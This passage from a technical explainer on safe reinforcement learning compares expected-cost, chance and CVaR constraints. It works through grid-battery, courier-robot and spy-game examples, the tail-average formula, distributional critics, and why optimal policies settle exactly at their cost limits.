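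Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulation of the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small model of a power grid, with a battery at one of its nodes. The agent charges the battery, discharges it or leaves it idle. The cost measures how badly the most heavily loaded power line is overloaded. The total discounted cost, with γ = 0.85, may exceed 0.30 with probability at most 0.15. The learner chooses from 145 simple policies.

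They compared the chance constraint with a limit on expected cost strict enough to guarantee it. By Markov's inequality, an expected cost of at most δd = 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 is enough. With known transition probabilities, the best single policy under the chance constraint had a return of 4.464, and the best mixture of policies under the expected-cost limit had a return of 4.455, about 0.2% less. With 5,000 samples for each of the 880 state-action pairs, or 4.4 million in all, their method found the best policy in all 60 trials. With 1,000 samples per pair or fewer, it could not certify any policy.

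The loss was much larger in a second, artificial test, where the agent chooses between safe actions and risky ones that may lead to a bad state. The substitute's return was 3.91, about 11% below the best deterministic policy's 4.40. An early visit to the bad state has a cost of nearly 1, about twice the threshold of 0.50, so a limit on the average cost allows such visits only about half as often as the chance constraint does.

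Some of that return is lost in exchange for extra safety, because the substitute also limits the size of violations. In the grid test, it guarantees that the discounted overload reaches 3, ten times the threshold, in at most 1.5% of episodes, whereas the chance constraint alone would allow 15%. Neither comparison tests what a policy does after a breach, because the 145 battery policies don't observe the remaining budget and the agent in the artificial test can visit the bad state only once.

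## What does a limit on CVaR allow?

A CVaR constraint, CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, limits the average of the worst costs, so it depends on how large those costs are. A chance constraint with d = 25, by contrast, counts a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 1,000.

### Finding the tail with one extra number

Averaging the worst episodes seems to require sorting them first. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, avoid this by computing the quantile and the tail average together:

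CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/α }

Take the ten equally likely costs 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40 and 150 again, with α = 0.2.

| t | Average excess over t | t + excess/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 120 |
| 10 | 18 | 100 |
| 20 | 15 | 95 |
| 40 | 11 | 95 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 |

The minimum is 95, the average of 40 and 150. Raising t by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(C > t)/α from the second, so it lowers the total as long as more than a share α of episodes cost more than t. The VaR, 20, therefore gives the minimum. Any t from 20 to 40 gives the same value here, because exactly two episodes in ten cost more than 20. The policy satisfies the constraint if the expression is at most d for at least one t.

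The definition of CVaR needs care when many episodes have the same cost, as is common when the cost counts unsafe steps. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. For α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of the ten costly episodes and ten free ones, so the CVaR is 50. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) defines CVaR as the average over episodes that cost at least the VaR. The VaR here is 0, so that definition covers every episode and gives 10. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) averages only the episodes that cost more than the VaR, which gives 100. Both definitions are correct for continuous distributions, where ties have probability zero. In general, CVaR is a weighted average of the VaR and the average loss beyond it (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002, *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*).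 In this example, each has a weight of one half.

### What the limit guarantees and what it still permits

The worst episodes cost at least as much on average as all episodes do, so a CVaR of at most d implies an average cost of at most d. The CVaR limit also implies the chance constraint with δ = α, because if a share α of episodes cost more than d, the worst share α would average more than d. Satisfying the other two constraints doesn't guarantee a CVaR of at most d. With d = 25 and α = δ = 0.2, the ten episodes in the table satisfy both, but their CVaR is nearly four times the limit.

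A stricter limit on the average does guarantee a CVaR limit when costs are nonnegative. The worst share α of episodes contributes α · CVaR_α(C) to the average and the rest contribute at least zero, so the CVaR is at most E[C]/α. Keeping the average at or below αd therefore keeps the CVaR at or below d. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) gives the same bound with an allowance for estimation error. Lu and Yi replaced their chance constraint with the same limit on the average, written as δd, so their replacement also guarantees the CVaR limit.

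To see what remains possible, take a cost x above d and let p be the probability that C is at least x. We know that p is less than α, so all of these episodes belong to the worst share α. They contribute at least px to a tail whose total contribution is at most αd. Hence, for nonnegative costs,

P(C ≥ x) ≤ αd/x for every x > d

For d = 25, the ceilings are as follows.

| Episode cost of at least | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
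|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.025% |

A policy that costs x with probability αd/x and nothing otherwise reaches the ceiling exactly. CVaR is still an average, though only over the worst fraction α of episodes, so a limit on it allows a catastrophe that is rare enough. With α = 0.05 and no cap on the cost of an episode, a CVaR limit of 25 permits a cost of a million once in 800,000 episodes, while the same limit on expected cost permits it once in 40,000.

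A CVaR constraint removes the chance constraint's incentive to exceed the cost limit. With α = 0.05, the hazard robot's best average return falls from 73.75 under the chance constraint to 25 under the CVaR constraint, which it can achieve only by cutting through exactly 25 times in every episode. Even the steady robot, which cuts through with probability 0.025 at each step, violates the CVaR constraint, because its worst 5% of episodes cost about 36 on average.

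A designer can also divide a CVaR limit among several kinds of harm. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) describes CVaR as coherent. Coherence includes subadditivity, which means that the CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs. If the CVaR is at most 10 for collisions and at most 15 for spills, it is at most 25 for their total. Quantiles are not subadditive, so two chance constraints with the same limits and δ = 0.05 guarantee only that the total stays within 25 in at least 90% of episodes.

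### A budget that starts at t

The excess max(C − t, 0) depends on the total cost of the episode, so the state must again include the remaining budget, which now starts at t instead of d. Chow and colleagues subtract each step's cost from this budget and, when the episode ends, add a penalty of λ/α for every unit of cost above t, so further costs still increase the penalty after the budget runs out. For fixed t and λ, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process.

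If t is fixed, the constraint is also linear in the occupancy measure of the augmented state, so the designer can again use a linear program. The designer solves one for each candidate t and keeps the best result. With whole-number costs and d = 25, there are only 26 candidates, because the VaR of any acceptable policy is a whole number from 0 to 25.

### Why a coin toss can break the limit

These programs can't be merged into one, because mixing two acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one. Let d = 25 and α = 0.1. Policy A costs 20 in every episode, so its CVaR is 20. Policy B costs 100 in 2.5% of episodes and nothing in the rest, so its CVaR is 25. If the agent chooses between them with a fair coin before each episode, the worst tenth of episodes consists of B's costly episodes, now 1.25% of the total, and A's episodes at 20 each. Their average cost is 30, so the mixture's CVaR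 exceeds d.

CVaR is concave in the probability distribution of the cost, so the CVaR of a mixture is at least the average of the CVaRs. Finance usually relies on a different property, that CVaR is convex in the random cost itself. An investor who splits money equally between two assets bears half of each loss, and if A and B were such assets, the combined CVaR would be 22.5. A robot can't average the costs of two routes this way, because it can't drive half of each on the same trip.

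Choosing between routes at random can still raise the average return under a CVaR limit. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, the delivery robot may take its short route (return 10, cost 40) on 5% of trips and its long route (return 4, cost 10) on the rest. Half of the worst tenth of trips then cost 40 and half cost 10, so their average cost is 25, which is within the limit. This policy has an average return of 4.3, while the only deterministic policy within the limit earns 4. Chow and colleagues cite a result that some deterministic policy is optimal for the CVaR-constrained problem if it observes the time and the accumulated cost. This example shows that the result can't hold for every constrained problem.

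### Plans that look wrong later

Suppose that a robot finds its corridor blocked in 5% of episodes and that the other 95% cost nothing. When the corridor is blocked, the robot can force its way through, which always costs 30, or take a detour, which costs nothing with probability 0.9 and 200 with probability 0.1. With α = 0.05, the worst 5% of episodes are those with a blocked corridor. At the start of an episode, the CVaR is therefore 30 if the robot plans to force its way through and 20 if it plans to take the detour. If the limit on CVaR is d = 25, the robot should plan to take the detour.

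Once the robot reaches the blockage, the other choice has the lower CVaR. The worst 5% of outcomes from that point cost 200 with the detour and 30 without it. CVaR is therefore time-inconsistent, meaning a plan that is best at the start can stop being best later, even if nothing unexpected happens.

A static risk measure, such as the CVaR of the episode cost, evaluates the whole episode once, from the start. A nested measure applies CVaR at every step to the cost of that step plus the risk of what follows, so later evaluations agree with earlier ones. In the example, the nested measure gives the detour a value of 200 from the start. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains agents on such nested measures, and *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) studies how efficiently an agent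 can learn under a broader family of them.

But nesting applies CVaR to a quantity that is already a CVaR, and repeating this over many steps gives extreme values. The robot that cuts through a hazard with probability 0.025 at each step has a per-step CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.05. Over 1,000 independent steps, its nested CVaR is 500, while its static CVaR is about 36. The nested value also doesn't correspond to a group of episodes that an inspector could collect and average. The static limit is easier to defend for a fleet operator or regulator who judges many episodes together, though someone standing in the blocked corridor has more reason to want the nested one.

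### Training a policy, step by step

The algorithm of Chow and colleagues adjusts the policy, t and λ together. The iteration below is rewritten to maximise return, with α as the tail mass. Its batch is the ten episodes above, with α = 0.2, d = 25, t = 10 and λ = 0.1.

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy and records each return R and cost C.
2. The algorithm moves t by −η_t λ(1 − p/α), where η_t is a step size and p is the share of episodes that cost at least t. Here p is 0.5, more than α, so t rises towards the quantile.
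3. Each episode gets the score R − (λ/α) max(C − t, 0), and a gradient step makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. The episodes that cost 20, 40 and 150 lose 5, 15 and 70 points. The others lose nothing.
4. The algorithm changes λ by η_λ times the estimated violation, which is t plus the average excess divided by α, minus d. This is 10 + 90 − 25 = 75, so λ rises. If λ settles at its preset maximum, the algorithm doubles the maximum and continues.

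The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that t adapts fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. As a result, t has effectively settled whenever the policy changes, and both have effectively settled whenever λ changes. Chow and colleagues use this separation to prove that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy, though a much better one may exist. The proof requires that some policy satisfies the constraint with some slack and that a few technical conditions hold.

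Scores for whole episodes are noisy, especially when episodes are long. Chow and colleagues therefore add actor-critic versions. In these, a second learned function, the critic, predicts future cost from the augmented state, and the policy can change after every step.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* adapts the scheme to reuse data from earlier policies. It adjusts t according to the share of recent episodes that cost more than t, as in step 2. But it updates the multiplier λ using t plus the average cost instead of the CVaR. If every episode cost 24 and the limit were 25, this sum would be 48 and λ would rise, even though the CVaR would be only 24. For the ten episodes in the batch, with t at the quantile, the sum is 44 and the CVaR is 95.

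### Learning the whole cost distribution

The algorithm can compute a CVaR from the output of a distributional critic, which predicts the distribution of the cost still to come after an action, whereas an ordinary cost critic predicts only the average.

WCSAC takes a shortcut and assumes that the distribution is Gaussian. One network learns the mean Q and another the variance V. The target for the mean is the cost c of the current step plus the discounted mean at the next one, Q′. The target for the variance follows from the same recursion applied to the squared cost:

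V = c² + 2γc E[Q′] + γ² E[V′ + (Q′)²] − Q²

The CVaR then has a closed form,

CVaR_α ≈ Q + √V · φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α = 0.1 this is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. The method can therefore tell a steady policy from an erratic one with the same mean, which an ordinary critic can't. Kim and Oh use the same formula but update the policy in small, bounded steps instead of relying on a multiplier.

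The Gaussian formula can greatly underestimate CVaR when costs are usually small and occasionally large. The policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. For α = 0.1, the formula gives 63, but the true CVaR is 100. The error can grow as α shrinks. For α = 0.01, the formula adds 2.7 standard deviations to the mean, but some distributions with the same mean and standard deviation have a CVaR almost ten standard deviations above it. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. If a policy costs 0 or 100 with equal probability, the formula gives 138 for α = 0.1, which is more than any episode can cost.

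*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) defends the shortcut by arguing that the algorithm must compute a CVaR at every update, and that assuming a light-tailed distribution is not very restrictive when the collision penalty bounds the loss. The second argument is weak because the cost of 100 in the example is also bounded.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, tested the assumption that the cost is Gaussian with a toy game in which spies choose how much risk to take on each mission. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to Gaussian, and the Gaussian critic kept the CVaR within the limit. In the other, spies who have gathered too little information retire after five missions, so the cost distribution has two peaks. With α = 0.1, the CVaR in this second version exceeded the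 limit under the Gaussian critic but not under a quantile critic. The Gaussian critic was safe in this version only when α was about 0.7 or more.

The quantile critic is a network that takes a state, an action and a fraction τ, and returns a cost that should exceed the true cost with probability τ. For τ = 0.9, its training loss penalizes predicting too low nine times as heavily per unit as predicting too high, so the 90% quantile minimizes the expected loss. Yang and colleagues compare the predictions with the current cost plus discounted predictions from the next step, then estimate the CVaR by averaging predictions for random values of τ between 1 − α and 1.

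An ordinary network of this kind can predict a lower cost for τ = 0.95 than for τ = 0.9. The robot navigation method avoids such crossings by adding a positive amount to each quantile to get the next one. Accuracy remains a problem in small tails. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in the CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error of the quantiles divided by √α, so for α = 0.01 the bound is ten times the quantile error.

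Even a perfect critic predicts the discounted cost that follows a given state and action, whereas the constraint applies to complete episodes, as Tetteh and Fleming point out. Suppose that the ten costly episodes in every 100 all begin in a difficult layout that the critic can distinguish from the others. It predicts a CVaR of 100 for those starts and 0 for the rest, an average of 10, but the CVaR across all episodes is 100 for α = 0.1. With d = 25, a multiplier updated from the critic's average would fall when it should rise. Because of the same concavity as in the coin toss, the average of the CVaRs of separate groups can be lower than the CVaR of the whole but never higher. Keswani and colleagues avoid the problem by updating λ from the CVaR of recently completed episodes.

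A distributional critic doesn't by itself limit the tail of the cost distribution. In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) learn the full distribution, but they use it to estimate the average more accurately and still constrain expected cost.

### Costs outside the tail

One objection to CVaR is that it ignores most episodes. If one policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, and another has a cost of 25 in 5% of episodes and zero in the rest, both have a CVaR of 25 at α = 0.05, even though the first policy's expected cost is twenty times as high.

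Krokhmal and colleagues suggest combining CVaR limits with different tail masses to shape the whole distribution. For example, a designer might require an average cost (the CVaR for α = 1) of at most 5, a CVaR of at most 25 for the worst 5% of episodes, and a CVaR of at most 200 for the worst 0.1%. The last limit reduces the largest possible share of episodes that cost 1,000 from one in 800 to one in 5,000. The agent needs only one record of accumulated cost for all of these limits.

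A spectral risk measure combines such averages into one weighted average of all the quantiles, in which a worse quantile never has less weight than a better one. One example is half the mean plus half the CVaR, which is 59.5 for the ten episodes with α = 0.2. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) develops distributional reinforcement learning for such measures.

Optimized certainty equivalents generalise the formula with t instead. For costs, they take the form

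min over t of { t + E[g(C − t)] }

where g sets the price of exceeding t. Choosing g(z) = max(z, 0)/α gives CVaR, and g(z) = z gives the mean. With g(z) = (e^{kz} − 1)/k the result is the entropic risk, (1/k) log E[e^{kC}], in which the price rises exponentially with the cost. A limit d on it implies P(C ≥ x) ≤ e^{−k(x − d)}, a ceiling that falls much faster than αd/x. With k = 0.01 and d = 25, at most about one episode in 17,000 can cost 1,000. The difficulty is k, which has no plain meaning like "the worst 5%", and Chow and colleagues note that it is often hard to choose.

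In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) apply these measures to the cost of individual steps instead of episodes. For a fixed t, each step then has its own modified reward, so any standard learning algorithm can find the policy, and the state doesn't need to include a budget. They also prove that their Lagrangian problem has the same solution as the constrained one if, for every t near the best value, some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. They criticise Chow and colleagues for not establishing this equivalence.

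This constraint depends only on the occupancy measure, so it can't distinguish the robot that cuts through hazards now and then from the one that does so at every step of one episode in 40. When each step costs 0 or 1, as in Lee and colleagues' navigation tasks, the CVaR of a step is the share of unsafe steps divided by α, capped at 1. Limiting it therefore amounts to a stricter limit on expected cost. Their approach adds more when the step cost is a continuous quantity such as speed, which they limit in their other tasks.

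### The return that the limit costs

Another objection is that a CVaR limit reduces reward too much. With d = 25, the delivery robot's best average return is 7 under a limit on expected cost and 4.3 under a CVaR limit with α = 0.1. In both versions of the spy game, Yang and colleagues found that returns fell as α shrank.

Part of this loss arises because the requirement is stricter, and a designer who finds it too large can raise α or d. A limit of 25 on the average and a limit of 25 on the worst tenth are different requirements, and the right number need not be the same for both. At d = 40, the delivery robot could take the short route on every trip.

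Another part comes from training. An agent that is penalized for every large predicted cost may stop trying actions that would have been both safe and rewarding. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore collects data with a separate policy that acts on optimistic estimates of reward and cost, while the policy that the agent finally uses is still subject to the full CVaR penalty. Better exploration helps only if the task has safe episodes with a high return. Tetteh and Fleming could bring the tail within the limit without a collapse in return on tasks where such episodes were common, but not where they were rare.

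## How do the three constraints judge the same choices?

Suppose a courier robot makes one delivery per episode. It has four routes and may choose among them at random. The steady route always costs 20. The kerb route costs 20 on 80% of trips and 30 on the other 20%, when the robot scrapes a kerb. The shortcut costs nothing on 97.5% of trips and 1,000 on the rest. The reckless route costs nothing on 95% of trips and 10,000 on the rest. The limits are d = 25 and δ = α = 0.05.

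| Route | Reward | Average cost | P(C > 25) | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Kerb | 8 | 22 | 20% | 30 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 25 | 2.5% | 500 |
| Reckless | 12 | 500 | 5% | 10,000 |

The shortcut's CVaR is 500 because accidents make up half of its worst 5% of trips. This is the highest CVaR possible with an average cost of 25.

### The best policy under each limit

Under the expected-cost limit, the robot should take the shortcut every time, for a reward of 10. Only the reckless route earns more, and each reckless trip adds 475 to the expected cost. To offset one such trip, the robot would have to switch about 158 others from the shortcut to the kerb route, losing 2 points of reward on each. Always taking the shortcut still leads to a cost of 1,000 once in 40 episodes.

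Under the chance limit, the robot should always take the reckless route. It has the highest reward, 12, and exceeds the threshold in exactly 5% of episodes. The cost in those episodes is 10,000, and the average cost is 20 times d.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give a similar example. Two plans each have three possible costs, with probabilities 40%, 40% and 20%. The first plan's costs are 1, 2 and 3, and the second's are 1, 1.99 and ten billion. With α = 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the second. They suggest thinking of a risk measure as the deposit a regulator would require from the robot's owner before letting the robot operate. If the regulator used the VaR at α = 0.05, the courier's owner would have to deposit 20 for the steady route, 30 for the kerb route and nothing for the other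 two.

The CVaR limit takes a little more work. The formula with the extra number t applies, and the best t is the VaR, which can't exceed 25. That leaves 0 and 20 as candidates, because these are the only possible costs up to 25. With t = 0, the average cost would have to be at most 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, and no route is that cheap. With t = 20, the constraint is

20 + (average excess over 20)/0.05 ≤ 25

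so the average excess can be at most 0.25. The steady route has none, so the robot can start from there and spend this allowance on better-paid routes.

| Route | Extra reward over steady | Average excess over 20 | Extra reward per unit of excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 24.5 | 0.16 |
| Reckless | 6 | 499 | 0.01 |

The kerb route is by far the best use of the allowance, which lets the robot take it in 12.5% of episodes. The robot takes the steady route in the rest, and its average reward is 6.25. The cost is 30 in one episode in 40 and never higher. This policy also meets the other two limits, with an average cost of 20.25 and a violation probability of 2.5%. The shortcut meets the chance and expected-cost limits, but the reckless route meets only the chance limit.

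The CVaR limit does not rule out disasters. The robot avoids them here because the kerb route lets it earn extra reward with a smaller increase in CVaR. If roadworks close that route, the robot should use the remaining CVaR allowance by taking the shortcut on 0.25/24.5, or about 1%, of trips. The average reward is then 6.04, and a cost of 1,000 occurs about once in 3,900 episodes. Even with the kerb route open, the robot should use the shortcut instead if the shortcut's reward rises above 30.5.

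The three preceding sections derived an upper bound on the share of very costly episodes under each limit. Here are the bounds for episodes costing at least 1,000, alongside the courier's share of such episodes.

| Constraint | Ceiling for any policy | Courier's best policy | Same, with the kerb route closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | d/x = 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance | δ = 5% | 5% | 5% |
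| CVaR | αd/x = 0.125% | 0 | 0.026% |

The courier reaches the first two ceilings exactly. It stays well below the third because its ordinary trips cost 20, which leaves only 5 of the 25 for accidents.

### What happens when the limits change

The next table varies d and keeps δ = α = 0.05 to show which results depend on the example's convenient numbers. Percentages are shares of trips.

| d | Expected-cost limit | Chance limit | CVaR limit |
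|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No policy qualifies | Reckless | No policy qualifies |
| 22 | Kerb | Reckless | Steady, with 5% kerb |
| 25 | Shortcut | Reckless | Steady, with 12.5% kerb |
| 30 | Shortcut, with 1.1% reckless | Reckless | Kerb |
| 50 | Shortcut, with 5.3% reckless | Reckless | Kerb, with 4.1% shortcut |

The middle column never changes, because the reckless route's cost is either 0 or 10,000 and every threshold in the table lies between the two. Lowering d to make the robot safer can have the opposite effect. At d = 10, the constraint rules out the steady route, which exceeds the threshold on every trip, but still allows the reckless route.

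The expected-cost result is the most sensitive to d. Lowering d from 25 to 22 removes the accidents that cost 1,000, and raising it to 30 introduces accidents that cost 10,000, about once in 1,900 episodes. A designer who set d = 25 because it seemed a reasonable average would probably not expect either change.

Under the CVaR limit, the robot avoids both the shortcut and the reckless route for any d from 20 to 30, but its average reward jumps from 6.5 to 8 when d reaches 30. Once the robot takes the kerb route on a quarter of its trips, scrapes make up all of the worst 5% of trips and the CVaR is 30. Taking the kerb route more often doesn't raise the CVaR further. The robot can therefore take the kerb route on almost 25% of trips when d is just below 30, and on all of them when d is 30.

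Under a chance limit, the permitted probability δ matters much more than the threshold. With d = 25 again, lowering δ to 2.5% makes the shortcut the best route. At δ = 1%, the robot should take the shortcut in 40% of episodes and the steady route otherwise, so it has an accident costing 1,000 in 1% of episodes. No value of δ makes the kerb route worth using at this threshold, because a scrape counts the same as an accident costing 1,000.

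Changing α has a milder effect. For every α up to 0.4, the best policy under the CVaR limit uses only the steady and kerb routes. The kerb route's share rises from 2.5% at α = 0.01 to 50% at α = 0.2 and 100% at α = 0.4. Above 0.4, the policy uses the shortcut more and more often. At α = 1, where the CVaR equals the average cost, the robot always takes the shortcut.

### Using more than one limit

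The obvious way to fix the chance limit is to add a limit on expected cost. With both limits at their original values, the reckless route is ruled out and the shortcut is the best route. The chance limit then makes no difference, since the shortcut would be best without it. If the designer also lowers δ to 1%, the result is the same as with that chance limit alone, an accident costing 1,000 once in 100 episodes. The courier is then safer than under either original limit, but less safe than under the CVaR limit.

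Adding a limit can also make the worst case worse. Suppose the designer adds a chance limit of δ = 1% to the CVaR limit, because scrapes on 2.5% of trips seem too many. The best policy is then 94.5% steady, 4.9% kerb and 0.6% shortcut. Allowing fewer scrapes frees part of the CVaR allowance, and the policy uses it for the shortcut, which adds little to the violation probability. An accident costing 1,000 now occurs about once in 6,500 episodes, whereas the best policy under the CVaR limit alone never cost more than 30. Both limits still hold, so checking only those would not reveal the change.

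Aviation regulators use several chance limits together, with lower probabilities for more serious failures. The US regulator's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (FAA, 1988) calls for an "inverse relationship" between the probability and severity of each failure condition. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that, in the stricter certification category, European rules for aircraft that take off vertically allow catastrophic failures at a rate of one per billion flight hours and minor failures at one per thousand.

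For the courier, a designer could require that at most 5% of episodes cost more than 25 and at most 0.1% cost more than 100. The best policy takes the kerb route on 24.5% of trips and the shortcut on 4%, for an average reward of 6.65. It reaches both limits, with scrapes on 4.9% of trips and accidents on 0.1%. This approach is easy to explain and check, but it still doesn't limit the cost of the worst accidents. If the shortcut were closed, the robot could take the reckless route on 2% of trips and have accidents costing 10,000 on 0.1% of trips.

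Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, combine a limit on the average with a limit on the spread. Their starting point is Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost using only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. They require that μ ≤ d and

(1/δ − 1) σ² ≤ (d − μ)²

Any policy that satisfies both conditions also satisfies the CVaR limit with α = δ, and therefore the chance limit. The courier could take the kerb route on only 6.3% of trips, about half as many as under the CVaR limit.

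The extra caution also reduced reward in their experiments. In one, an agent crossed a small frozen lake, and its cost was allowed to exceed 5.5 in at most 2% of episodes. Their method earned an average return of 0.67, against 0.93 for a method that limits CVaR. However, 87% of their method's 30 training runs kept to the 2% limit, compared with 53% for the CVaR method, so in practice some of the caution makes up for errors in training.

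Because CVaR ignores ordinary episodes, *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) combines it with expected cost in a different way. It first finds the lowest possible CVaR, then the lowest expected cost among the policies that achieve it. In episodes that are going well, the agent can switch to the policy with the lowest expected cost without changing the CVaR, as long as the total cost is certain not to exceed the VaR.

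### Which harm suits which limit

When a harm either happens or doesn't, and is equally bad each time, the choice of constraint hardly matters. If the cost is 1 when the harm occurs and 0 otherwise, an expected-cost limit of δ is the same as a chance limit of δ. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on robot motion planning, shows that a CVaR limit on such a cost is equivalent to a stricter chance limit. With α = 0.05, a CVaR limit of 0.5 caps the probability of harm at 2.5%, so a designer might as well state the probability directly. Chow and colleagues likewise recommend chance constraints where there is a well-defined failure state.

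Both they and Majumdar and Pavone give a less convincing example, collisions, which range from a scraped bumper to an injured pedestrian. Wang and Chapman (2021) argue in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* that when a car can't avoid a crash, what matters is how much acceleration the people involved experience. A chance constraint on collisions gives the car no reason to brake once a crash is certain, so it suits collisions only if they are all about equally bad.

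When severity varies, CVaR is usually the better choice. Wang and Chapman suggest it for the highest water level in a drainage system, where a deep flood does far more damage than a shallow one. They reject variance for this purpose because it penalises unusually low water as much as unusually high water. For trading losses, the Basel Committee (2016), which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, so that capital requirements would capture tail risk. The successor to the 2016 standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, kept the change.

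However, CVaR can take a long time to compute. For a simulated drainage system, Wang and Chapman needed 136 hours on 30 processor cores to optimise the CVaR, compared with 10 minutes for the entropic risk, although they had not written their code for speed. If harms are small and frequent, an expected-cost limit is simpler and loses little. Majumdar and Pavone consider it justified when the cost distribution is known not to have a long tail. The courier's designer could use it if they knew that the steady and kerb routes were the only ones.

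CVaR also requires a cost that measures severity, and AI safety benchmarks often lack one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for their levels. With the 174 benchmarks without levels, a developer can limit how often violations occur but not how bad they are. Adding an arbitrary scale wouldn't solve this, because an average is meaningful only if a harm rated 4 is twice as bad as one rated 2.

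Most real systems cause several kinds of harm, and each can have its own limit. The courier might have an expected-cost limit on electricity, a chance limit on late deliveries and a CVaR limit on damage to property. In *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) studied how hard such combinations are to solve. If all the limits apply to the same quantity, linear programming can find a suitable policy efficiently, even with limits on the quantity's average, VaR and CVaR. With CVaR limits on several different quantities, the problem is NP-hard. A mixture of two acceptable policies can violate a CVaR limit, so the agent may have to commit to one option at each of many choices, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of choices.

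## Why do trained agents settle at the cost limit?

With the original limits, the courier's best policies reached each one exactly. Optimal policies typically do this, and the most common training methods also push agents towards the limit.

### Unused allowance can buy reward

The delivery robot's long route earns a return of 4 at a cost of 10, and its short route earns 10 at a cost of 40. If the robot always takes the long route, its average cost is 15 below the limit of 25. Switching 1% of trips to the short route adds 0.06 to the average return and 0.3 to the average cost, which stays within the limit. The robot can keep increasing its return this way until half of its trips use the short route and the average cost reaches 25.

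The general argument works the same way. Write J_R for a policy's expected return and J_C for its expected cost. Suppose policy A has a cost below d, while policy B earns more but costs more than d. An agent that follows B in a share ε of episodes and A in the rest has

- an expected return of J_R(A) + ε[J_R(B) − J_R(A)], which is higher than A's, and
- an expected cost of J_C(A) + ε[J_C(B) − J_C(A)], which is at most d if ε ≤ (d − J_C(A))/(J_C(B) − J_C(A)).

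A therefore can't be optimal. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, if every policy with the highest possible return exceeds the limit d, then every optimal policy for the constrained problem has an expected cost of exactly d.

The argument relies on randomisation. Without it, the delivery robot would leave 15 of its cost limit of 25 unused. The result also applies to a neural network only if it can represent a policy as good as the true optimum.

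Mixing exhausts the other two limits as well. A mixture's probability of violation is the weighted average of its policies' probabilities, so the same argument applies with P(C > d) in place of J_C and δ in place of d. CVaR needs an extra step, because a mixture's CVaR can be higher than the weighted average. Let t be A's value-at-risk. The formula for CVaR as a minimum over t gives

CVaR_α(mixture) ≤ CVaR_α(A) + (ε/α) × (B's average excess over t − A's average excess over t)

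If B's average excess is finite, the right-hand side approaches A's CVaR as ε shrinks. So if A is below the CVaR limit, a small enough share of B can be added without exceeding it, as with the courier's kerb route.

### The price of the last unit of cost

For the expected-cost constraint, the Lagrange multiplier λ at the optimum satisfies a condition called complementary slackness:

λ(J_C − d) = 0

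At the optimum, either the average cost equals the limit d or the Lagrange multiplier λ is zero. If λ is positive, a slightly higher limit would allow more return, and λ is the slope of the return-cost frontier at d.

The delivery robot's frontier rises from a return of 4 at a cost of 10 to a return of 10 at a cost of 40, so its slope is 6/30 = 0.2. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 increases the best return from 7 to 7.2. Above 40 the frontier is flat and λ is zero, because the robot already takes the short route every time. The courier's frontier has several slopes. Each extra unit of allowed cost adds 1 point of reward between limits of 20 and 22, 0.67 between 22 and 25, and only 0.004 just above 25.

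Kushwaha and colleagues interpret a high λ as a sign that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce cost. This is true of the last unit of cost removed, but not necessarily of the total reduction. The delivery robot's λ is 0.2 whether the cost limit is 11 or 39, but the robot gives up 5.8 points of return at a limit of 11 and only 0.2 at a limit of 39.

An optimal policy can leave part of its allowance unused if no costlier policy earns more reward. For example, if δ rose from 5% to 10%, the courier would still take the reckless route every time and exceed its cost threshold in 5% of episodes.

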